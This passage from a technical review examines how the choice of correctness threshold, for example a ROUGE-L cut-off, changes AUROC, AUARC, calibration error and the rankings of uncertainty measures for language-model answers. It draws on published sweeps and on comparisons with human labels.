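| 0.5 | a, b | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.8 | a | 1 | 0.67 |

X and Y each misorder one pair of answers relative to the correctness scores. X ranks c above b, and Y ranks b above a. AUROC counts a pair only if the threshold separates it, with one score below τ and the other at or above it. A threshold of 0.8 separates a from b but not b from c, so only Y's mistake lowers AUROC. A threshold of 0.5 separates b from c but not a from b, so only X's mistake does. At 0.3 neither pair is separated, and the two measures have the same AUROC.

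Someone has to read answer b to determine which measure is better, because the arithmetic alone doesn't show whether b is correct. Y should have the higher AUROC if b is a right answer worded differently from the reference, while X should if b is a wrong answer that happens to share words with it. Without this check, a researcher could choose the threshold that favours a preferred method. Ielanskyi and colleagues deliberately selected correctness functions, including their thresholds, to show that the choice could raise individual uncertainty methods in AUROC rankings.

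The same problem arises wherever researchers divide a graded outcome in two. Gneiting and Walz (2019), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, give the example of a Mayo Clinic trial on a chronic liver disease. The trial recorded survival in days, but a standard ROC analysis of blood markers needs a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival beyond four years. If the outcomes take m distinct values, there are m − 1 useful ways to divide them, each with its own ROC curve and AUROC. Gneiting and Walz call the sequence of curves a "ROC movie", and they also average the curves to avoid relying on one threshold. The four answers above allow three divisions, and the ten answers in the earlier example allow seven because they have eight distinct scores.

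AUROC can change far more than ECE when only a few labels change. Suppose that 99 of 100 answers are correct and the one incorrect answer has the lowest confidence, so AUROC is 1. Raising the threshold slightly then relabels the highest-confidence answer as incorrect. The 98 correct and 2 incorrect answers now form 196 correct-incorrect pairs, and the correct answer has the higher confidence in only 98 of them, so AUROC falls to 0.5. ECE changes by at most 0.01. Correctness scores clustered at 0 and 1 therefore limit changes in AUROC less than changes in ECE, especially when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

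### Areas that depend on the share of correct answers

When moving the threshold changes the share of answers labelled correct, it also changes the AUPRC and AUARC that a random confidence measure would get. The measure's expected AUROC is always 0.5, but its AUPRC is roughly the share of positive cases. If correct answers are the positive cases, random confidence on a large dataset with the same score distribution as the ten-answer example would have an AUPRC of about 0.7 at τ = 0.3 and 0.2 at τ = 0.8.

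Precision depends on how many correct and incorrect answers there are to accept. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example of a classifier that accepts 60% of positive cases and 40% of negative ones. With ten cases of each kind, it accepts six positives and four negatives, so precision is 0.6. With five positives and fifteen negatives, it accepts three positives and six negatives, and precision falls to 0.33. The ROC curve uses only the two acceptance rates, which are the same in both samples.

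Huang and colleagues describe two versions of AUPRC, one that treats correct answers as the positive class and one that treats incorrect answers as positive. A higher correctness threshold lowers the random baseline of the first version and raises that of the second.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) concludes that AUPRC's dependence on the share of positives can be desirable or undesirable, depending on the context. It is useful if the share matches what people will encounter when they use the model. If only 20% of a model's answers are right, for example, users need to know that many of the answers they accept will be wrong. But if the figure is 20% because a researcher set τ at 0.8 instead of 0.3, the lower AUPRC may be a poor measure of the risk to users.

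AUARC has a moving baseline too. Rejecting answers at random leaves accuracy unchanged on average, so the AUARC of a random measure equals the accuracy a. The best possible AUARC also depends on a. A perfect measure rejects every incorrect answer first. After it has rejected a share r of the answers, accuracy among the rest is a/(1 − r), until it reaches 1 at r = 1 − a. For a large dataset, the area under this curve is

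$$\mathrm{AUARC}_{\max}=\int_0^{1-a}\frac{a}{1-r}\,dr+a=a\,(1-\ln a)$$

This formula closely reproduces the upper limits that *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) reports for TriviaQA. The limit was 0.607 for OPT, which had 25.75% accuracy, and 0.992 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which had 87.42%.

For a large dataset with the same proportions as the ten-answer example, the range from random to perfect would be as follows.

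| Threshold | Accuracy | AUARC, random confidence | AUARC, perfect confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.52 |

An AUARC of 0.6 would be worse than random at the lowest threshold, better than random at the middle one, and impossible at the highest, so an AUARC is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the accuracy.

Researchers can correct for this by measuring where a result falls between random and perfect. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules, does so for the area under the risk-coverage curve, which tracks the error rate instead of the accuracy. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) only subtracts the area that a perfect confidence measure would get, which is 0.048 at an error rate of 29%.

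The correction can make a large difference. In Lin and colleagues' results, counting the distinct meanings among sampled answers gives an AUARC of 0.39 for OPT and 0.93 for GPT-3.5-turbo. On a scale from random to perfect, these scores are about two fifths of the way up for OPT and about half for GPT-3.5-turbo, so most of the difference between the raw figures comes from the models' accuracy. The correction can also remove a threshold's effect on the baseline, but it can't prevent the reversal between X and Y, because X is still perfect at 0.8 and imperfect at 0.5, and Y is still the opposite.

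### Recalibration at one threshold

Developers often recalibrate a confidence measure by fitting a function that converts its raw values into the accuracy observed on labelled answers. The fitted function depends on the correctness threshold τ, as do the conversions that put semantic entropy on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the model that always states 70%, recalibration at τ = 0.3 changes nothing, because its accuracy at that threshold is already 70%. Recalibration at τ = 0.8 replaces every 70% with 20%, the model's accuracy at the stricter threshold. This reduces ECE to 0 at τ = 0.8 but makes the model underconfident by 50 percentage points at τ = 0.3.

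Suppose a confidence measure is perfectly calibrated at both τ₁ and τ₂. Among the answers with confidence p, a share p must score at least τ₁, and the same share must score at least τ₂, so no answers can score between the two thresholds. If any answers do, no single set of confidence values can be perfectly calibrated at both thresholds, even with more data or a more flexible calibration function.

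A forecast that gives a separate probability for each threshold avoids the conflict. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) calls a forecast of a numerical outcome "threshold calibrated" if its probabilities are calibrated at every threshold. In the ten-answer example, the model would have to give a 70% chance of scoring at least 0.3, a 50% chance of scoring at least 0.5 and a 20% chance of scoring at least 0.8. The usual confidence measures give only one number per answer, so they can match at most one of these probabilities.

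Calibrating to a single threshold makes sense when the threshold has a practical meaning. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) recalibrates forecasts at a cut-off fixed in advance, for instance to decide whether to issue a warning. The warning level defines the event that the probability refers to. A ROUGE-L score of 0.3 has no comparable meaning for someone who wants to know whether a factual answer is true.

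Lin and colleagues, for example, had GPT-3.5-turbo grade answers from 0 to 1 and counted grades above 0.7 as correct. They then showed that simple recalibration could make their confidence scores match the probability of a correct answer, which here means the probability of a grade above 0.7. How well this approximates the probability that the answer is right depends on how often the grading agrees with actual correctness. In a human check of the grading, Lin and colleagues found an accuracy of about 0.95.

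Recalibration can do harm when labels agree less well with the truth. Hanada and Futami found that fitting confidence to labels from fallible human annotators, without correcting for their errors, can worsen calibration to the true labels. Collecting more examples generally does not remove the bias. Their correction estimates how often each annotator accepts wrong cases and rejects right ones, and assumes that these error rates do not vary with the model's confidence. A thresholded similarity score resembles a fallible annotator whose error rates change with τ, so a developer would have to estimate them again for every threshold.

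## How large is the effect in published experiments?

In published tables, changing the correctness threshold changes a confidence measure's AUROC by anywhere from less than 0.01 to almost 0.1. The ranking of the measures usually stays the same when the threshold changes slightly, such as from 0.3 to 0.5, but some measures switch ranks when it changes more. Most of this evidence comes from language models released between 2022 and 2024.

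### Six measures on TriviaQA

Researchers usually run a threshold sweep, keeping the answers, correctness scores and confidence values fixed while recomputing the metric at many thresholds. In 2024, Huang and colleagues ran a sweep with GPT-3.5-turbo on 11,322 TriviaQA questions, using ROUGE-L to score correctness.

They compared negative log-likelihood, semantic entropy, verbalised confidence and three measures of disagreement among sampled answers. Negative log-likelihood is the logarithm of the sequence likelihood with its sign reversed, so it ranks answers exactly as sequence likelihood does.

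Negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other measures at thresholds below 0.2, but it was the best of the six above 0.8. Published papers use thresholds at both ends of this range. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 exceeds 0.1, while Kim and Kang used a strict exact-match rule, which amounts to a threshold close to 1. Two research groups with the same answers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about negative log-likelihood.

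### Other tasks, scorers and metrics

Huang and colleagues repeated the AUROC sweep on the paper titles in Meadow, and the results again depended heavily on the threshold. Some of the variation at high thresholds may be noise, because few generated titles are that similar to the published ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 titles passed, for example, an AUROC of 0.7 would have a standard error of about 0.07.

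They also measured AUARC and AUPRC as the threshold changed. On TriviaQA, they tested GPT-3.5-turbo with METEOR and with BERT similarity, and Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model from 2023, with ROUGE. They present all of these sweeps as further evidence of inconsistency, but a change in AUARC or AUPRC is weaker evidence than a reversal in AUROC, because their random baselines also change with the threshold. In the METEOR sweep, part of the change probably comes from METEOR's penalty on one-word answers.

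*Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024) describes a similar sweep with Llama-2-7b-chat on COVID-QA, a set of medical questions. It covers three versions of a new measure and five existing ones, with two scorers. The threshold affected each measure to a different degree. With sentence similarity as the scorer, every answer passed at a threshold of 0.1. The researchers had to exclude that threshold because AUROC is undefined without at least one incorrect answer.

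### Eight measures on science questions

Huang and colleagues published their sweeps as curves, but *Probabilities Are All You Need* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2025) gives the numerical values for a smaller sweep. It introduces PRO, a measure that uses only the probabilities of the most likely sampled answers, and compares it with seven other measures at ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. Gemma-7B, a small open model from 2024, answered the questions, which came from the science dataset SciQ.

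| Measure | AUROC, τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | Change from 0.1 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | 0.757 | 0.787 | 0.832 | +0.075 |
| Average log-likelihood per token | 0.751 | 0.765 | 0.818 | +0.067 |
| Semantic density | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.750 | +0.009 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.726 | 0.755 | 0.823 | +0.097 |
| Average similarity of samples | 0.721 | 0.699 | 0.716 | −0.005 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.657 | −0.002 |
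| Entropy | 0.649 | 0.678 | 0.708 | +0.059 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.628 | 0.622 | 0.636 | +0.008 |

PRO has the highest AUROC at every threshold, the result that Nguyen and colleagues emphasise, but the order of the other measures changes. Between thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, negative log-likelihood rises from fourth to second, overtaking semantic density and the average log-likelihood, and entropy overtakes its length-normalised version. In total, three of the 28 pairs among the eight measures change order over this range, and only one does between 0.3 and 0.5.

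The threshold changes the gaps between measures more than their order. At a threshold of 0.3, negative log-likelihood leads semantic density by 0.014, which could be treated as a tie. At 0.5, it leads by 0.073. PRO's average advantage over the next-best measure is 0.024 across the 15 combinations of model and dataset in the paper's main experiments. Negative log-likelihood gains four times as much from the change of threshold alone.

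The four measures that gain clearly from a higher threshold all use token probabilities and ignore meaning. The three that take account of meaning (semantic density, semantic entropy and the average similarity of samples) hardly change. Length-normalised entropy is an exception, because it ignores meaning but also hardly changes. The gain for negative log-likelihood agrees with what Huang and colleagues found on another model and dataset. One plausible reason is that a high threshold favours answers that use the exact wording of the reference, and sequence likelihood is the probability of an exact wording.

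PRO's lead also depends on the threshold. It is 0.022 at a threshold of 0.3 and at most 0.010 at the other four. The main experiments used 0.3, and the researchers tuned one of PRO's settings on about 100 validation questions for each model and dataset. If they also used 0.3 to label the answers for that tuning, the tuning could explain part of the larger lead. The sweep covers only one of the 15 combinations, so it can't show whether PRO stays ahead in the combinations where its lead was smaller.

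### Why the effect can be small

In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested several grading rules and concluded that their results were "relatively insensitive" to the choice. They compared semantic entropy with length-normalised entropy, using OPT models on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage. They graded answers using ROUGE-L with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, ROUGE-1, which gave almost the same results as ROUGE-L, and exact matching.

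The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy figures. It shows what share of the answers that fail the stricter rule had passed at 0.3.

| Dataset and rule | Accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, normalised entropy | Newly incorrect, as a share of all incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.3 | 50.6% | 0.828 | 0.802 | – |
| TriviaQA, 0.5 | 45.6% | 0.835 | 0.810 | 9% |
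| TriviaQA, exact match | 39.4% | 0.828 | 0.808 | 18% |
| CoQA, 0.3 | 82.4% | 0.767 | 0.753 | – |
| CoQA, 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.738 | 0.729 | 25% |
| CoQA, exact match | 64.6% | 0.675 | 0.673 | 50% |

On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy changes by at most 0.007. On CoQA, it falls by 0.029 at a threshold of 0.5 and by 0.092 under exact matching. Semantic entropy stays ahead throughout, but its lead on CoQA shrinks from 0.014 to 0.002. Kuhn and colleagues consider exact matching too demanding for CoQA because its answers are longer and vary more in wording.

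Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 moves AUROC four times as far on CoQA as on TriviaQA. It relabels about 6% of the answers on CoQA and 5% on TriviaQA, so the number of changed labels can't explain the difference. The size of the incorrect group probably matters more. The model got most CoQA questions right, so each incorrect answer has a large effect on AUROC, and the relabelled answers make up a quarter of the incorrect group at the 0.5 threshold.

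The effect of group size has a simple limit. Suppose a higher threshold relabels k answers as incorrect. Let n₊ be the number of correct answers at the lower threshold τ₁ and n₋ the number of incorrect answers at the higher threshold τ₂. A pair of answers that both keep their labels counts equally towards both AUROCs. Pairs that include a relabelled answer make up a share k/n₊ of all the pairs at τ₁ and k/n₋ of those at τ₂. AUROC can therefore change by at most the larger of the two shares:

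$$\bigl|\mathrm{AUROC}(\tau_2)-\mathrm{AUROC}(\tau_1)\bigr|\;\le\;\max\!\left(\frac{k}{n_+},\,\frac{k}{n_-}\right)$$

When the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the limit on the change is 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.25 on CoQA. The measured changes are much smaller than either limit, but the change is also larger on CoQA.

The limit also helps to explain how Huang and colleagues could find reversals on TriviaQA, where most ROUGE-L scores lie near 0 or 1. GPT-3.5-turbo was much more accurate than OPT, and Lin and colleagues graded about 87% of its answers as correct. Suppose that 13% of its answers are marked incorrect at a low threshold and another 10% at a high one. Then 10 of every 23 incorrect labels are new, and AUROC could change by up to 0.43. Relabeling 10% of OPT's answers would have far less effect, because about half of them were already incorrect.

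The results also depend on which measures are compared. Kuhn and colleagues compared two closely related entropies computed from the same samples, so only one pair could change order. Huang and colleagues compared 15 pairs. They also tested more extreme thresholds and included negative log-likelihood, the measure that changed most in the sweep by Nguyen and colleagues.

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) also examines OPT models but, unlike Kuhn and colleagues, finds that the rule for deciding correctness can considerably affect AUROC. The paper compares several rules and uses ChatGPT as the grader for its question-answering experiments. Its finding covers the whole grading rule, including the scorer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the threshold.

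### Robustness of a different quantity

Claims of robustness can also concern an assumption behind confidence measures rather than the measures' ranking. In *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption, shared by many measures, that correct answers resemble a model's other answers to the same question more than incorrect ones do. They sampled 30 answers per question and separated correct from incorrect answers using ROUGE-L thresholds of 0.5 for question answering and 0.2 for summaries. They then repeated the analysis with other thresholds on five datasets and found that support for the assumption was robust.

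The experiments measured the average similarity of correct answers to the other samples, minus the same average for incorrect answers. This difference is large in question answering because short answers tend to match completely or not at all. It can stay large even when two confidence measures swap ranks.

Xiao and colleagues compared confidence measures by AUROC in an experiment separate from their threshold analysis. On CoQA, averaging the similarities with a geometric or harmonic mean gave an AUROC of 0.85, and the ordinary mean gave 0.82. The threshold analysis is good evidence that the hypothesis doesn't depend on one threshold. However, it provides little evidence about which measure is best, because it doesn't test whether the difference of 0.03 would hold under another definition of correctness.

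### Calibration error

Most published threshold sweeps measure AUROC, AUARC or AUPRC. Few seem to measure calibration error, and none of the studies above tests how the Brier score changes with the threshold.

Accuracy figures alone can put a lower bound on ECE, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between overall accuracy and average confidence. When Kuhn and colleagues switched from a threshold of 0.3 to exact matching on TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 0.112, while the confidence values stayed the same. For any confidence measure on a scale from 0 to 1, the ECEs under the two rules therefore add up to at least 0.112, so at least one of them is 0.056 or more. On CoQA the sum is at least 0.178. The AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA was 0.828 under both rules, so a stable AUROC is not evidence that ECE is stable.

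*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a range of correctness thresholds, although its task is summarisation. Seven open models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, wrote one-sentence summaries of scientific abstracts. The researchers measured calibration with smooth ECE, a variant that uses a smoothed curve instead of bins. The table gives averages over the seven models for sequence likelihood before and after recalibration on labelled summaries.

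| ROUGE-L threshold | Summaries counted as correct | Smooth ECE, raw | Smooth ECE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 60% | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | about 22% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | about 6% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the raw error by more than 90%, even though the summaries and confidence values stay the same. Sequence likelihood is usually very low for a summary of about 25 words, and Subramani and colleagues found it underconfident on this task. A stricter threshold lowers accuracy, bringing it closer to the low confidence values. At 0.4, nearly every summary counts as wrong, so a measure that gave them all a confidence near zero would look well calibrated.

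The apparent benefit of recalibration shrinks too, from 0.17 at a threshold of 0.2 to 0.02 at 0.4. In one case, the threshold also changes which of two measures has the lower error. ACUTE trains a classifier to predict correctness from a model's internal activity. On the largest Qwen3 model, one version of it has about half the error of raw likelihood at 0.2 (0.20 against 0.39). At 0.4 its error is slightly higher (0.03 against 0.02), though a difference that small could be chance.

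None of these sweeps tests question answering with a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models give fewer incorrect answers to the older quiz questions, so the same number of relabelled answers would make up a larger share of the incorrect group. AUROC could therefore be more sensitive to the threshold than it was for OPT.

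## How do researchers choose a threshold, and does it match human judgement?

Researchers often take a threshold from earlier papers, usually 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for ROUGE-L, and few check the resulting labels against human judgement. In the studies that did, the threshold that agreed best with human judgement ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, depending on the dataset, the style of the model's replies and how researchers measured agreement.

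### Conventional thresholds

Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers and recorded which scorer each paper used and sometimes its threshold. Seven entries include a ROUGE threshold: two use 0.3, three use 0.5 and two use 0.7.

Secondary sources can omit a paper's threshold or give only one of several, so the original paper is worth checking. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.7 and repeated its experiments at 0.8 and 0.9, but its entry in the survey has no threshold. Kuhn and colleagues used 0.3 and also reported results at 0.5, so later papers can cite them for either value.

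It also matters whether an answer that scores exactly at the threshold counts as correct. Some papers accept it, while others, including the one by Chen and colleagues, require a higher score. The reply "Notts County" scores exactly 0.5 against the misspelled reference "nots county", so it passes a rule of "at least 0.5" and fails a rule of "above 0.5". Short answers can get only a few different scores, including 0.5.

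Thresholds for embedding similarity are even harder to compare. *ConU* (2024) uses 0.7, according to Ilia and Aziz, and *INSIDE* (2024) uses 0.9, according to Santilli and colleagues. The two papers use different encoders, so 0.9 is not necessarily the stricter threshold.

Three of the seven papers with a recorded ROUGE threshold report ECE, but their values are not comparable because each paper defines a correct answer differently. *GENUINE* (2025) uses ROUGE-1 at 0.3. *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding* (2024) uses ROUGE at 0.3 and an LLM judge. *Towards Harmonized Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models* (2025) combines ROUGE-L at 0.7 with an LLM judge.

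Even a change between two strict thresholds can affect the results. When Chen and colleagues raised their threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the accuracy of OPT-2.7B on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied Wikipedia passages, fell from 36.0% to 27.4%. For any confidence measure between 0 and 1, the ECEs at these two thresholds must add up to at least 0.085. If papers published every answer with its correctness score, readers could recalculate ECE at a common threshold.

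### How often researchers check

Ilia and Aziz took their papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research in computational linguistics. They searched the titles for words such as "uncertainty" and "calibration", which left 600 papers, and then read titles, abstracts and methods to find the 67 relevant ones.

An LLM judge was the most common scorer (26 papers), followed by word overlap (19), exact or approximate matching (14), semantic similarity (11) and human labels (6). Some papers used more than one method, and Ilia and Aziz could not identify the method in 7 papers. AUROC appeared in 40 papers, ECE in 26 and the Brier score in 10.

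Of the 61 papers with automated scoring, only 14 (23%) compared the scores with human judgement. This comparison was rarer in papers that used word overlap, where the threshold matters a great deal. By the survey's list, 3 of the 19 word-overlap papers included it, compared with 8 of the 26 that used an LLM judge. The survey omits papers published elsewhere, including Kuhn and colleagues', but Ilia and Aziz looked at a small number from other venues and found a similar pattern.

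### Agreement with four annotators

Santilli and colleagues compared their four annotators' labels for 450 answers with the output of each scorer. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the scorer and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts an answer. Kappa is 1 when they agree on every answer. If the person accepts 60 of 100 answers and the scorer rejects all 100 at a given threshold, they agree on 40, which is the number expected by chance, so kappa is 0.

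An LLM judge and AlignScore, with a threshold of 0.5, agreed most closely with the annotators. ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1 was next closest. Most of the other word-based and embedding scorers did worse, and some combinations of scorer and threshold showed no agreement. Santilli and colleagues attribute this to thresholds that give nearly every answer the same label, as in the example above.

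For ROUGE-L F1 and Sentence-BERT similarity, agreement with human judgement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold varied with the dataset and the length of the replies. If the prompt had asked for bare answers instead of full sentences, a much higher threshold might have worked on the same questions. AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall were much less sensitive to the threshold.

The annotators were told to ignore their own knowledge and decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference in the context of the question, not whether it was true. Extra detail was acceptable unless it contradicted the reference. Under these rules, the reply "A bad excuse" would fail against the reference "half a loaf", even though it is defensible. A threshold fitted to such labels can correct for differences in wording but not for gaps or mistakes in the reference answers.

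The check also covered only part of the study. Santilli and colleagues compared confidence measures on four models and four datasets, but the annotators saw answers from only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They saw no answers from SQuAD, because its questions would have required them to read the passages.

### Fitting a threshold to human labels

To fit a threshold, researchers have people label a sample of answers right or wrong. They try many thresholds, keep the one whose labels agree best with the human labels, and test it on labelled answers they didn't use to choose it.

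In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) fitted a threshold this way for a related task. A model reads a conversation and states the user's hidden aim in one sentence, and GPT-4.1 rates from 0 to 1 how similar this sentence is to a reference. Two experts sorted 300 of these sentences into four levels of similarity, and the researchers counted the top two levels as correct. They tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept 0.66, which had the highest F1. They used 0.66 for all 2,817 conversations and all six models in the benchmark.

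F1 here measures agreement with the experts. At the threshold of 0.66, the experts accepted 82.4% of the sentences that passed (precision), and 97.0% of the sentences they accepted passed (recall), which gives an F1 of 0.891. The researchers chose the threshold using these same 300 sentences, so F1 would probably be lower on new ones. The difference is likely to be small because they fitted only one number.

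The threshold's leniency is a bigger problem for measuring calibration. For every 100 sentences the experts accepted, the threshold accepted about 118, made up of 97 of the same sentences and 21 others. This inflates measured accuracy, so an overconfident model looks less overconfident than it is. The most accurate of the six models scored 61%, but if the same ratio applied to it, the experts would accept only about 52% of its sentences. A researcher who mainly wants to measure ECE could instead choose the threshold at which the scorer and human judges accept the same number of answers. This would correct the overall accuracy, but the accuracy within confidence bins could still be wrong.

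### Labelling only the doubtful answers

Chen and colleagues reduced the labelling work by assuming that an answer with a ROUGE-L score of 0 is almost always wrong and one with a score of 1 is almost always right. They labelled only OPT-2.7B answers that scored in between, 200 from each of three datasets. The assumption sometimes fails. For example, "Llanddewi Brefi" is correct but scores 0 because it is spelled differently. Such exceptions don't affect which threshold makes the fewest errors, because an answer that scores 0 or 1 gets the same label at every threshold in between. But because the method leaves those answers out, it can't measure how accurate the threshold's labels are overall.

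A random sample can contain very few answers that help researchers choose between two thresholds. In Kuhn and colleagues' results for OPT on TriviaQA, about 5% of answers scored between 0.3 and 0.5. A random sample of 200 would include about ten of them, and the choice between thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 would depend on those ten.

Chen and colleagues report precision and recall for detecting wrong answers, which the table converts from percentages into counts. Each cell gives the number of wrong answers the threshold accepted, then the number of right answers it rejected.

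| ROUGE-L threshold | CoQA (160 wrong, 40 right) | TriviaQA (160 wrong, 40 right) | SQuAD (139 wrong, 61 right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 124 / 0 | 141 / 0 | 71 / 1 |
| 0.4 | 87 / 0 | 95 / 2 | 37 / 7 |
| 0.5 | 63 / 2 | 60 / 3 | 29 / 18 |
| 0.6 | 47 / 3 | 59 / 4 | 28 / 20 |
| 0.7 | 16 / 10 | 2 / 24 | 8 / 41 |
| 0.8 | 5 / 24 | 0 / 37 | 2 / 49 |
| 0.9 | 1 / 38 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 60 |

Most of the partly matching answers were wrong, so a threshold of 0.3 performed badly on this sample. On TriviaQA, it counted 141 of the 160 wrong answers as correct. Total errors were lowest at 0.7 on CoQA and TriviaQA (26 each) and at 0.4 on SQuAD (44).

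On TriviaQA, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the label of 77 of the 200 answers from correct to incorrect. People accepted only 20 of those 77. Many of the 77 probably score 0.67, the score of a one-word reply that matches one word of a two-word reference. Thresholds of 0.65 and 0.7 may therefore give very different labels, while 0.5 and 0.6 give almost the same ones.

The best threshold also depends on the measure of agreement. On SQuAD, F1 for detecting wrong answers is highest at a threshold of 0.8 (0.84, compared with 0.82 at 0.4), but kappa from the same counts is only 0.23 at 0.8, compared with 0.54 at 0.4. The 0.8 threshold catches nearly all the wrong answers but also rejects 49 of the 61 right ones. F1 doesn't count the right answers that a threshold accepts, so rejecting most of them has little effect on it. If right answers were the positive class, as they are for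 Kim and colleagues, F1 would be 0.71 at 0.4 and only 0.32 at 0.8. A paper that reports a threshold with "maximum F1" should therefore name the positive class.

### Thresholds based on the cost of errors

Chen and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 because each rejects at least 90% of the wrong answers in the sample. They prioritised this over minimising total errors because they had safety-critical uses in mind, where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. To create labels for training their own confidence measure, they used 0.9, after checking ten answers to each of 50 training questions per dataset and finding that no wrong answer passed.

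Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), a team at the investment company BlackRock, recommend a similar approach in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*. The developer first asks the people responsible for a system how many errors of each kind they can tolerate. If they can tolerate wrongly accepting 5% of bad outputs, for example, the developer finds the threshold that gives this rate on labelled training data and checks it on separate test data. The researchers also recommend cross-validation, which repeats the procedure with a different part of the data held back each time.

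The harm errors cause is a good basis for deciding which outputs a system should show its users, but a weaker one for labelling the answers used to test confidence. At a threshold of 0.7, two thirds of the correct SQuAD answers in Chen and colleagues' sample are labelled wrong, and a confidence measure is penalised for correctly giving them high values. Cautious users can still guard against errors later by accepting only high-confidence answers, without changing which answers count as correct.

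Sarmah and colleagues also describe two methods for setting a threshold without human labels. One places it at the lowest point between two peaks in the distribution of scores. This separates high scores from low ones, but the low peak may contain correct answers that are worded differently. The other assumes the scores are normally distributed and sets the threshold using an interval around their mean. They warn that scores clustered near 0 and 1 violate this assumption. Their formula also divides by the square root of the sample size, so with enough data the threshold approaches the mean score, regardless of which answers are correct. Researchers still need labels to check whether either threshold works.

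### Using the same threshold elsewhere

A threshold that suits one model can work poorly for another, even with the same scorer and dataset. For OPT-2.7B on TriviaQA, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 gave the fewest errors on partly matching answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, Ilia and Aziz found that a threshold of 0.1 was among the best of the automated graders they tested, while 0.3 was only mediocre. The style of the replies probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues prompted OPT-2.7B with five sample questions and short answers such as "Chicago", while models trained to follow instructions often give longer replies.

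Training on a dataset also changes how a model words its answers. Before such training, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the number of OPT-2.7B's SQuAD answers counted as correct by 24%. After training, the reduction was only 6%, presumably because the model had learned to word its answers like the references.

In the same study, the threshold also affected AUROC for GPT2-XL. Before training on SQuAD, the AUROC of the model's length-normalised likelihood fell from 0.52 to 0.46 when the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9. The AUROC of P(True), the probability that the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is right, rose from 0.61 to 0.69. After training, the AUROC of each of the six measures changed by no more than 0.01. A result that holds at several thresholds after training may therefore not hold at those thresholds before training.

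Some researchers rely on another study's human check. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that predict correctness from a model's internal activity. They graded answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B mainly with AlignScore, citing its agreement with human judgements in Santilli and colleagues' study. The annotators in that study had judged answers from a different model, and had seen only one of the four question-answering datasets that Stacey and colleagues used for testing, TriviaQA. Stacey and colleagues also used the continuous AlignScore, whereas the kappa values measure agreement after applying a threshold.

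Stacey and colleagues limit their claim about human agreement to short answers, but they also used AlignScore for summaries and long medical answers. They repeated the test with other scorers. On long outputs from datasets that one classifier had not trained on, the classifier scored 0.03 with AlignScore and 0.14 with an LLM judge, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. This shows that the choice of scorer matters for outputs that the original human check didn't cover, though it doesn't show which scorer was right.

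Ilia and Aziz call transferring such decisions from published work to a new setting "a gamble" and recommend a new human check each time. They found that relatively few labels were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. With 100 held-out answers and 90% agreement, the standard error is 3 percentage points. That is precise enough to reject a threshold whose grades match human judgement only 70% of the time, but not to choose between two thresholds whose agreement differs by a point or two.

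## When do labelling errors favour one confidence measure over another?

Labelling errors favour a confidence measure when they depend on something that also affects the measure, such as answer length. Errors unrelated to confidence make every useful measure look worse, but on average they do not change the measures' ranking. Santilli and colleagues derive both results for AUROC. This matters when choosing a correctness threshold, because two thresholds can cause the same number of errors on different kinds of answer.

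### Errors unrelated to confidence

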